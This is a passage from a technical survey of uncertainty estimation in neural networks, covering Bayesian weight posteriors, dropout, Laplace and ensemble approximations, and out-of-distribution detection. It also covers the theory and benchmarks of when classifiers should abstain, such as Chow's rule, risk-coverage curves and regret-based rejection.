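| Ensemble of five | 99.4% | 0.983 | 89.3% | 0.743 |
| Density-informed | 99.5% | 1.000 | 89.3% | 0.679 |

For digits, the density model was a flow on raw pixels. Pixel densities fail mainly on images simpler than the training data, and Japanese characters are generally more intricate than digits, which makes the flow's near-perfect result less surprising.

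On the spectra, the ensemble detected stars clearly better at the same accuracy. Two of the evidential methods in the table had learned to always answer "quasar", which is right for 77.1% of the familiar spectra. Carlotti and colleagues blame the weak detection on features that stars share with the familiar classes and on a training set too small for good density estimates. Both problems directly affect a feature density, whereas the members of an ensemble can still make different predictions for a star even when each one gives it features similar to those of the familiar classes.

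## Uncertainty from a Bayesian posterior over network weights

In the Bayesian view, the members of an ensemble disagree because many settings of a network's weights fit the training set about equally well. A classifier that uses only one setting ignores what the others would predict.

### Averaging over weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), the probability of each setting w of the weights before any data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred at zero for each weight. The training data D turn the prior into the posterior over weights:

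p(w|D) ∝ p(w) · product over training examples of p(y_i|x_i, w)

To predict a label, Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of all settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice it uses M samples w_m from the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x, w_m)

Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds only a single highly probable setting.

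The samples also allow a split of the uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy measures the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the weights were known, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, and represents epistemic uncertainty. The table shows both quantities, in nats, for two pairs of equally probable models.

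| Predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows, but only the models in the top row disagree.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) interprets mutual information as the regret expected under the posterior when the loss is logarithmic. In the top row, one of the two models is right. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) gives an average loss of 0.693, while the right model would give 0.325, so the regret is 0.368. This holds only if the posterior is sound, because mutual information does not include errors that all the sampled models share.

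### Four approximations and a reference

No formula gives the posterior of a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average over some cheaper collection of weights.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to minimize the KL divergence between them. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop. In a typical implementation, which *BBQ-Networks* (2016) describes for a dialogue system, each weight has its own independent Gaussian. Learning a mean and a standard deviation for every weight doubles the number of parameters. Such a q has one peak and leaves out all dependence between weights, whereas the true posterior has a complicated shape with many peaks.

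Dropout is normally active only during training, where it helps prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time and averaging many passes, each with different units missing. They interpreted this as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a distribution directly on functions. Training requires no extra computation, but each prediction takes many passes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may be unable to run these in parallel.

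The spread of dropout predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. If a unit is off 12.5% of the time, the standard deviation of its contribution is 38% of the mean, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. Training can reduce the effect on the output by spreading a feature over many units, but nothing makes the spread of predictions depend on the amount of data. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses this 12.5% rate, chosen after a search in which accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%. That is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but it doesn't test whether the spread is right. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that dropout changes the Bayesian model itself. On problems with a known exact answer, dropout's posterior gave the true model zero probability.

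The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian centred on the weights of a trained network. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A sharply curved loss means that the data determine the weights well. For the two classes on the line, a classifier with a single weight s gives the right-hand class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−sx)). With 1,000 training points and a flat prior, the second derivative at s = 4 is about 5.4, so the posterior standard deviation of s is about 1/√5.4 = 0.43. The method needs no retraining, and packages such as *laplax* (2025) automate it, but the Gaussian describes the posterior only near one solution.

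A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train and run as a single network. The members land on different peaks of the posterior, but the ensemble doesn't sample the region around each peak. An earlier section described how to distil an ensemble into one Dirichlet network.

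*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides a reference for judging approximations to the posterior. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the true posterior over weights if run long enough. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Deep ensembles came closer to the resulting predictions than standard variational inference did, even though they did not originate as a Bayesian method.

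The reference is imperfect. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that separate runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corrupted images. This is more than the variation within a run, which suggests that the runs had not all explored the same posterior.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the posterior average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. Its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images was small, as these AUROCs show:

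| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Distance to class Gaussians in feature space | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The score for the posterior samples was the highest probability in their average prediction, so the comparison doesn't test mutual information. But a feature-based detector that needs much less computation did better on both collections.

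### Why sampled networks should disagree far from the data

The usual argument for expecting high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is that the training data fix a network's outputs only near the training examples. Combinations of weights that affect only the outputs elsewhere would keep their prior distribution, so networks sampled from the posterior would agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

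This could repair the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, that the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 as an input moves away from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone limits the confidence of a two-class network. Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of that layer's weights. The average prediction is then approximately σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

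z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator therefore grows in proportion too, and so does the square root below it. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence can't exceed

σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The predicted label doesn't change, since z has the same sign as the original logit μᵀφ.

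A limit below 1 may still be very close to 1. On the line, μ = 4 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so z levels off at about 14.8, which is a confidence of 0.9999996. As with the retrained classifiers in an earlier section, no plausible weight gives a different answer at x = 10. In a larger network, λ_min corresponds to the direction that the data determine best, and it shrinks as data accumulate, so the guaranteed limit tends to 1.

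To get useful limits, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance so that the network was confident on familiar images and uncertain on random noise. They then multiplied noise images by 100, far beyond the range of real pixels. With two CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar data, average confidence on this noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995. But average confidence on the familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

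The proof covers only two classes, and results with ten were less consistent. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method had an AUROC of 1.000 when trained on CIFAR-10 but only 0.096 when trained on digits. For digits, the most detailed approximation over all layers raised it to 0.973. Ordinary photographs left less room for improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964. The last-layer version added little computing time, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 100 to 151 for the all-layer versions.

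In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) remove the confidence that remains far from the training data. In a finite ReLU network, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. They add infinitely many ReLU features, in a form that is easy to compute, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation then tends to zero, and the class probabilities approach equality. This guarantee comes from a deliberate choice of prior, since there are no training data that far away.

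### Dependence on the prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection with detecting unfamiliar inputs. If only two functions are possible and they differ at every input, a few observations in one region are enough to tell which is right, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, even far from the data. Whether sampled networks disagree far from the data depends on the prior over functions, which follows from both the architecture and the prior over weights.

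To rule out errors of approximation, they studied infinitely wide networks, which become Gaussian processes with an exact posterior for regression. The prior of such a process is a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. The posterior variance of the function at x is

k(x, x) − Σ β_i(x) k(x, x_i)

where the sum runs over the training examples and the coefficients β_i depend on x and the data. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, k(x, x) is constant and the sum behaves roughly like an estimate of density. Uncertainty is then high wherever data are rare. Hein and colleagues proved something similar for RBF networks, whose class probabilities become nearly equal far from all training examples.

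The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties. Its k(x, x) varies with x, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between k(x, x′) and the distance from x to x′. On two-dimensional data, its uncertainty followed the data less well than the RBF kernel's, and finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved the same way. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, the most certain picture of clothing had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain test digit. This shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not by how much.

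Using the RBF kernel everywhere would make predictions less accurate on some data. On data from a periodic function, the RBF prior had about twice the test error of a periodic prior (0.029 against 0.014). The periodic prior was also confident far beyond the data, because it assumes that the pattern continues. That confidence is correct if the pattern does continue, but it makes the uncertainty useless for detecting inputs outside the training range.

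Predicting regret and detecting unfamiliar inputs are therefore different tasks. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled. They used the spread of human labels as the true class probabilities, which let them compute the regret directly. The methods' ranking for identifying regret was largely different from their ranking for OOD detection, and some methods near the top on one criterion were at the bottom on another. A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is thus weak evidence that a method estimates regret well, and a low AUROC does not rule this out.

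### Pixels that are always zero in training

More accurate inference can also make predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images. The posterior average from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. On clean images, the posterior average was more accurate than the single network by more than five percentage points.

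Their explanation is easiest to see with MNIST, where the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. A unit in the first layer computes

ReLU( w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b )

If pixel x_1 is zero in every training image, its weight w_1 has no effect on the training predictions, so its posterior is exactly its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random value for w_1. This is harmless until a test image has noise in the corners, where the training pixels were always zero. The random weights then pass that noise to the rest of the network. If 100 such pixels rise to 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of α, the input to the unit shifts by a random amount with standard deviation √(100 · 0.5²) · α = 5α. In ordinary training, weight decay pulls the same weights to zero, so noise in the corners has no effect.

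The argument for Bayesian uncertainty relies on these random weights, because they make the sampled networks give different predictions for unusual inputs. This disagreement is useful if the input is a letter or a shoe, but harmful if it is a readable digit with some noise around it.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond black pixels to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant over the training images, and to small image patches in convolutional networks. To check this, they added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The posterior average lost accuracy, while the single network lost almost none. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

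Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because every member has undergone weight decay. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training. Their better results on corrupted images thus come partly from departing from the true posterior. (A later section covers large comparisons under shift.)

Izmailov and colleagues also propose a prior that gives first-layer weights very little variance along directions in which the training images barely vary. With this prior, the posterior average became competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, though a single network was still better when the contrast changed. The prior must also reduce the disagreement among sampled networks that could reveal an unfamiliar input, at least when the input is unusual only along those directions.

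### Bayesian generative models

A generative classifier can also average over its parameters, and for Gaussian classes there is an exact formula. Suppose that a class has n training points on the line, with sample mean m and sample variance s². Under a standard vague prior, averaging over all plausible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution:

p(x|y, D) ∝ [ 1 + (x − m)² / ((n − 1)(1 + 1/n) s²) ]^(−n/2)

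Its tails fall off as a power of the distance, much more slowly than a Gaussian's, because the true variance might be larger than the sample estimate.

If each of the two classes on the line has ten points, with sample means of −2 and +2 and sample variances of 1, the averaging gives the right-hand class a probability of 0.975 at x = 10, whereas Gaussians with these means and variances give it practically 1. At x = 100 the probability is 0.60, and it tends to 0.5 further out. The density at x = 10 is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, still low enough to refuse the input. With 500 points per class, the probability at x = 10 is again practically 1. The averaging accounts for uncertainty about the means and variances, but it still assumes that each class is Gaussian.

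Deep generative models have no such formula, but one can train several and compare their densities. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, score an input by

mean of log p_m(x) − variance of log p_m(x)

over five separately trained models, with a low score marking an unfamiliar input. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 with one model to 1.000. Averaging alone doesn't help, as Nalisnick and colleagues had found, so the variance must be responsible. It can easily outweigh the mean because it grows with the square of the disagreement. In Nalisnick and colleagues' flow, the house numbers had a lead of about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats. A standard deviation of 48 nats between models would cancel that lead, if the models agreed on familiar images.

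Choi and colleagues themselves say that the method should not work. With an ensemble of simple Gaussians, the score is highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall, so the score can't identify points there as atypical. They suspect that the density a flow assigns to images of house numbers depends heavily on its random initial weights and training settings.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the mean and use only the disagreement. They sample many settings of an autoencoder's weights with an approximate form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compute

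D(x) = 1 / Σ w_m², where w_m = p_m(x) / Σ p_j(x)

With five models, D is 5 if all give the input the same density and close to 1 if one gives it a far higher density than the rest. A low D indicates that the input is unfamiliar. The weights w_m are very sensitive to differences in log density. If one model's log density is 5 nats higher than the others', D falls to about 1.05, even when the log densities are in the thousands.

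The table gives AUROCs from their comparison, in which every method used autoencoders. The Bayesian autoencoder is the version that samples both encoder and decoder weights.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Density | Mean minus variance | Bayesian autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | MNIST digits | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.921 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.814 |
| Eight kinds of clothes | Two other kinds | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.683 |

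Choi and colleagues' method did worse than density in every row, so its near-perfect result with flows doesn't carry over to every generative model. Disagreement did better throughout, but it was weakest on new classes in a familiar style, where the corrected densities also failed.

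## Deciding when to abstain

An uncertainty score ranks inputs, but the level of uncertainty at which a classifier should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, perhaps the price of a doctor's time. If the top class probability is p_max, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. The classifier should therefore answer when

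1 − p_max ≤ c, or equivalently p_max ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces it to a 1957 paper, in which Chow also solved the problem with a limit on the share of abstentions instead of a penalty for each one. The penalty can vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and the classifier abstains when x is between about −0.55 and 0.55. It abstains on 6.8% of normal inputs and has an error rate of 0.58% on the rest, compared with 2.3% if it answers everything. The average loss per input falls from 0.023 to 0.012, but the classifier still answers at x = 10.

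A posterior network instead computes counts from the density of each class. With these counts and 500 training points per class, the classifier answers on the right only between about 0.58 and 4.54. Beyond 4.54, the right-hand class has fewer than 8 units of evidence, so the flat prior lowers its probability below 0.9. The classifier also abstains on about 1% more of the normal inputs.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact probabilities impossible in practice. The costs of errors and abstentions can be just as hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

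### Risk and coverage

One can avoid prices by measuring how often the classifier answers and how well. Let g(x) be 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of loss · g(x), divided by coverage

A user can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes how to set the coverage. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the confidence that 10% of held-out inputs fall below, which can be found without labels. With exact probabilities, the solution to both problems, like Chow's, is a threshold on the expected loss at each input.

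Moving the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a classifier labels five images, and its third and fifth most confident answers are wrong. Accepting the images one by one, most confident first, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, 0.197, is the area under the curve. The best order would put both errors last and give 0.13, while a random order would average 0.4. Rescaling so that the best order scores 0 and a random order scores 1 gives a normalized area of 0.25. The rescaling matters when comparing methods because the raw area also depends on the classifier's total number of errors.

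Geifman and El-Yaniv used these curves to compare softmax confidence with the variance of repeated dropout predictions, a score designed to capture uncertainty about the weights. The two scores performed nearly identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, dropout variance was much worse at finding the network's mistakes. At 60% coverage, the error rate was more than 20% with dropout variance and 10% with softmax confidence.

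### A threshold with a guarantee

Choosing the threshold that gives 1% errors on held-out data does not ensure 1% errors later, since the held-out sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this. Their program takes a finished classifier, sorts held-out labelled examples by confidence and tries a series of thresholds by binary search. For each threshold, let n be the number of examples that the classifier answers and m the number that it gets wrong. The program solves the following equation for b:

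Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/k, summed over j from 0 to m

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left side is the chance of seeing m errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, so a true rate above b would make so few errors very unlikely. Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and dividing it by k, the number of thresholds tried, corrects for trying more than one. With 5,000 held-out examples, k is 13. If δ is 0.001 and the classifier makes no errors on 1,000 accepted examples, b is still 0.94%.

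The table shows some of their results with softmax confidence and δ = 0.001. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks.

| Images and network | Error limit | Error on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
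| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |

The measured error stayed below the limit in all 38 tests. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, because with a poor one the classifier answers fewer inputs to stay below the limit. The limit applies to the average error over all answered inputs, so the error rate within one class can be much higher.

The proof requires that the held-out examples and the later inputs come independently from the same distribution. Suppose one later input in ten comes from a new class near 10 on the line. The classifier with the 0.9 threshold answers all of these wrongly, and its error rate on answered inputs rises from 0.58% to about 11%. A drifting sensor that adds 1 to every reading would instead raise the error rate to 3.5%. A density threshold would catch the inputs near 10 but miss nearly all the errors caused by the drift. Those errors fall between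 0.55 and 2, where training inputs were common. The original held-out sample contains no evidence of either change. New labelled examples from the changed conditions would allow a new guarantee for them.

### Combining error risk and unfamiliarity

If one expects unfamiliar inputs, the costs can include them. Let p_in be the density of familiar inputs and p_out that of OOD inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for three costs. Apart from a common scale, these are 1 for a wrong answer on a familiar input, c for refusing a familiar input, and d for answering an OOD input, where d also reflects how common such inputs are. At a given x, answering adds

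p_in(x) · (1 − p_max) + d · p_out(x)

to the average cost, and refusing adds c · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the classifier should abstain when

(1 − p_max) + d · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c

When d = 0, this is Chow's rule. If mistakes on familiar inputs carry no penalty, the rule depends only on the density ratio. The same reasoning shows why a density ratio is the best detector when its background model matches the true source of OOD inputs. Refusing a small region loses familiar inputs in proportion to p_in and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_out, so the best regions to refuse first are those where p_out/p_in is highest. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A density threshold is the special case in which OOD inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates.

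On the line, assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly between −20 and 20, with c = 0.1 and d = 0.01.

| Input x | Error probability | Density-ratio term | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | abstain |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | answer |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹¹ | abstain |

The rule answers when |x| is between about 0.56 and 4.96. A threshold on confidence alone can't do this, because confidence is higher at x = 10, which the rule refuses, than at x = 2, which it answers. A threshold on density alone can't either, because one high enough to refuse x = 0 would also refuse every input with |x| above 3.6. That includes 5% of normal inputs, and the classifier gets practically all of those right. Applying a separate limit to each quantity comes closer but is still not optimal. Two limits of 0.1 would let the classifier answer an input with an error probability of 0.07 and a ratio term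 of 0.07, although answering it has a loss of 0.14 and refusing it has a loss of 0.1.

The range is similar to the one that density-based counts gave, and for a reason. If r is the exact error probability and e the total evidence, the error probability according to the counts is

r + (1 − 2r) / (2 + e)

The added term grows as the density falls, much as the ratio term does when OOD inputs are evenly spread. But the added term's size depends on the number of training examples, whereas the combined rule sets the size of its ratio term by the penalty for answering an OOD input.

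Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach the same form of rule from limits instead of prices. They require the classifier to accept at least a share t of familiar inputs, and minimize

(1 − a) · selective risk + a · share of OOD inputs accepted

where a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of OOD inputs and the selective risk counts familiar inputs only. The best score is then

expected loss at x + t · a / (1 − a) · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

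This holds for any given classifier, even a bad one, and the user does not need to know how common OOD inputs will be. A detector with only one score is therefore generally suboptimal for this task. SIRC, an earlier heuristic that combines a confidence score and an OOD score by multiplication, is also generally suboptimal, though Franc and colleagues confirm that it works very well in practice.

### When confidence points the wrong way

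When test data include classes missing from training, a classifier can be more confident in answers that are less likely to be right. Suppose an image could belong to one of three classes with probabilities 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, and the third class was missing from the training data. A perfectly trained classifier would rescale the first two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. It would choose the first class with 90% confidence but have only a 9% chance of being right. For another image, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would be 67% confident and have a 60% chance of being right. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would accept the first answer and reject the second, even though the second is more likely to be right.

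Narasimhan and colleagues prove that no fixed confidence threshold is safe against this. In their simplest case, all known classes are equally likely, so the classifier's confidence is the same no matter how probable the unknown class is. This example is a worst case. On real photographs, confidence usually falls somewhat for new classes, as the AUROCs for softmax show.

The combined rule avoids the problem, but it needs p_out, and ordinary training data contain no information about p_out. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning method that sees only familiar data can get close to the best rule for every possible source of OOD inputs, however many examples it has. This is because the same training set is compatible with different sources, which may require refusing different inputs. A method therefore has to assume something about the OOD inputs or obtain examples of them.

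Franc and colleagues propose recording unlabelled inputs while the classifier is in use. If a share q of these are OOD, their density is q · p_out + (1 − q) · p_in. A second classifier learns to tell the recorded inputs from an equal number of training inputs, and its odds at x estimate the ratio R of the two densities. The required ratio follows:

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = (R − (1 − q)) / q

With q = 0.1 and odds of 1.9, it is 10. In the experiments, this beat SIRC and the single-score detectors. It had the advantage of access to the kind of OOD inputs it was later tested on, which is realistic only if the source of those inputs stays the same.

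### Abstaining on regret

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains on ambiguous inputs even if its class probabilities are exact. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only when more training data could improve the answer. They penalize an answer by its regret, which is its loss minus that of the best possible predictor, and penalize abstaining by a fixed amount δ. E(x) is the regret at x averaged over the posterior, and the classifier should abstain when E(x) > δ. The proof is as short as the one for Chow's rule, since the expected penalty at each input is E(x) for answering and δ for abstaining.

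With logarithmic loss, E(x) is the mutual information between the label and the weights. If the loss only counts errors, it is

E(x) = average over models of the top probability − top probability of the average prediction

The table applies this formula to pairs of equally probable models.

| Predictions | Chance of error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
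| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0 |

With an abstention cost of 0.1, Chow's rule abstains on all three inputs, but the regret rule abstains only on the input in the top row. The models in the bottom row disagree about the probabilities, but their disagreement doesn't affect the choice of class. Their mutual information is 0.06 nats, so under logarithmic loss the regret would not be zero.

Whether to answer the ambiguous input in the middle row depends on what happens after a refusal. Refusing gains nothing if a better-trained model then gets the same input, but a doctor who can order another test may well do better than a coin toss. The regret rule also depends on the quality of the posterior, and it answers at x = 10 on the line if every plausible model predicts the same class there.

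Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated regression problems with cubic curves and exact posteriors. Abstaining based on estimated regret gave the smallest area under the regret–coverage curve at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with little data, when most of it was epistemic, but fell behind as the training set grew. The experiment confirms the theory where its assumptions hold, but it did not test how well the rule works with the approximate posteriors of neural networks.

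### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may care about both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues look for the rule that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping both selective risk and selective regret below given limits. Let A(x) be the loss of the best possible predictor and E(x) the true regret, so that the classifier's expected loss is A(x) + E(x). Giving each limit a price, u for risk and v for regret, turns the problem into a separate decision for each input. The classifier should answer when

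u · (A + E) + v · E ≤ 1

Dividing by 2u + v makes the weights on A and E add up to 1:

(1 − λ) · A + λ · E ≤ τ, where λ = (u + v) / (2u + v) and τ = 1 / (2u + v)

The weight λ ranges from ½, when only risk matters and the rule is Chow's, to 1, when only regret matters. It cannot be below ½ because regret counts towards both limits, while noise counts only towards risk. The proof assumes that the score varies continuously. This assumption often fails when the loss only counts errors, because the regret is then exactly zero for many inputs.

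They give an example with two images and logarithmic loss. One is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the classifier correctly gives both a probability of 0.5, so A is 0.69 nats and E is 0. The other certainly shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60. A user who cares only about risk should refuse the ambiguous image first, while one who cares only about regret should refuse the clear one first. The order switches when λ reaches about 0.54.

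### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

Paplhám and colleagues ran the fourteen-method comparison mentioned in the previous section on CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained the networks on ordinary single labels. The table shows six of the fourteen methods, with ranks in brackets. The AUROC is for detecting CIFAR-100 images, and the other columns are areas under risk–coverage and regret–coverage curves with logarithmic loss, where lower is better. SWAG is an approximate Bayesian method that samples weights from a distribution fitted to snapshots taken late in training.

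| Method | AUROC | Risk, normalized | Regret, normalized | Regret, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.899 (2) | 0.479 (5) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.058 (1) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |
| Posterior network | 0.837 (6) | 0.602 (13) | 0.576 (13) | 0.319 (12) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.288 (2) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
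| Natural posterior network | 0.256 (14) | 1.716 (14) | 1.858 (14) | 0.514 (13) |

Of the fourteen methods, the ensemble was best at detecting CIFAR-100 but eighth at ranking its own regret, while SWAG was eleventh at detection and second at ranking regret. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.18, and it was 0.04 when the images to be detected were less like CIFAR-10. Chance differences between training runs do not explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from separate runs had a correlation of 0.93.

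The normalized area is not enough to choose a classifier. The evidential network was the best at ordering its own regret, but its class probabilities were so poor that its raw area was the worst of all. The ranking of classifiers also depends on the loss. The evidential network fell from first to thirteenth at ordering regret when the Brier score replaced logarithmic loss.

Detection and regret also ranked the methods differently on eight collections of specialized images, such as microscope pictures, plankton and trees. The networks here trained on the full spread of human labels. On the five collections where the regret rankings were stable between training runs, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.21. Deep deterministic uncertainty had the highest average AUROC, 0.921, but was fourteenth of fifteen methods on regret, with a normalized area of 0.949, hardly better than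 a random order. Its score is the density of an image's features, and on these collections an image's rarity was only weakly related to how wrong the class probabilities were.

Rankings by risk and by regret had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, where regret made up most of the risk, but only 0.25 on one collection of tree images, where regret was 23% of the risk. Mixing separate estimates of A and E should help most in cases like the tree images. For the typical method, however, the best mixture came only 9% closer to the ideal trade-offs on that collection than the best single estimate. The theorem concerns the true values of A and E, and current methods do not estimate them well enough to benefit much.

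### Detection and abstention in fetal ultrasound

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar split in a medical setting. Their main classifier decides whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained networks on the same images to recognize the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's body mass index group. In total they trained 160 networks, one for each combination of four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five random starts.

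They then tested images of the same four body parts from another site and from less advanced scanners in Africa. The main classifier's accuracy fell at the other site and fell further on the African images. For almost every uncertainty method, the networks trained to recognize scanners were the best at flagging both groups as unfamiliar. Recognizing a scanner depends on texture and noise, and these images differed in both. For images of other body parts from the original source, the networks trained on anatomy were the best detectors by far.

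Wong and colleagues used each network's uncertainty to choose which images the anatomy classifier should refuse, then measured accuracy on the rest at every level of coverage. On both groups of shifted images, the anatomy networks' uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy than the scanner networks'. This went against their expectation that the better detectors would also be better guides for abstaining. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still clearly show a femur, and refusing it loses a correct answer.

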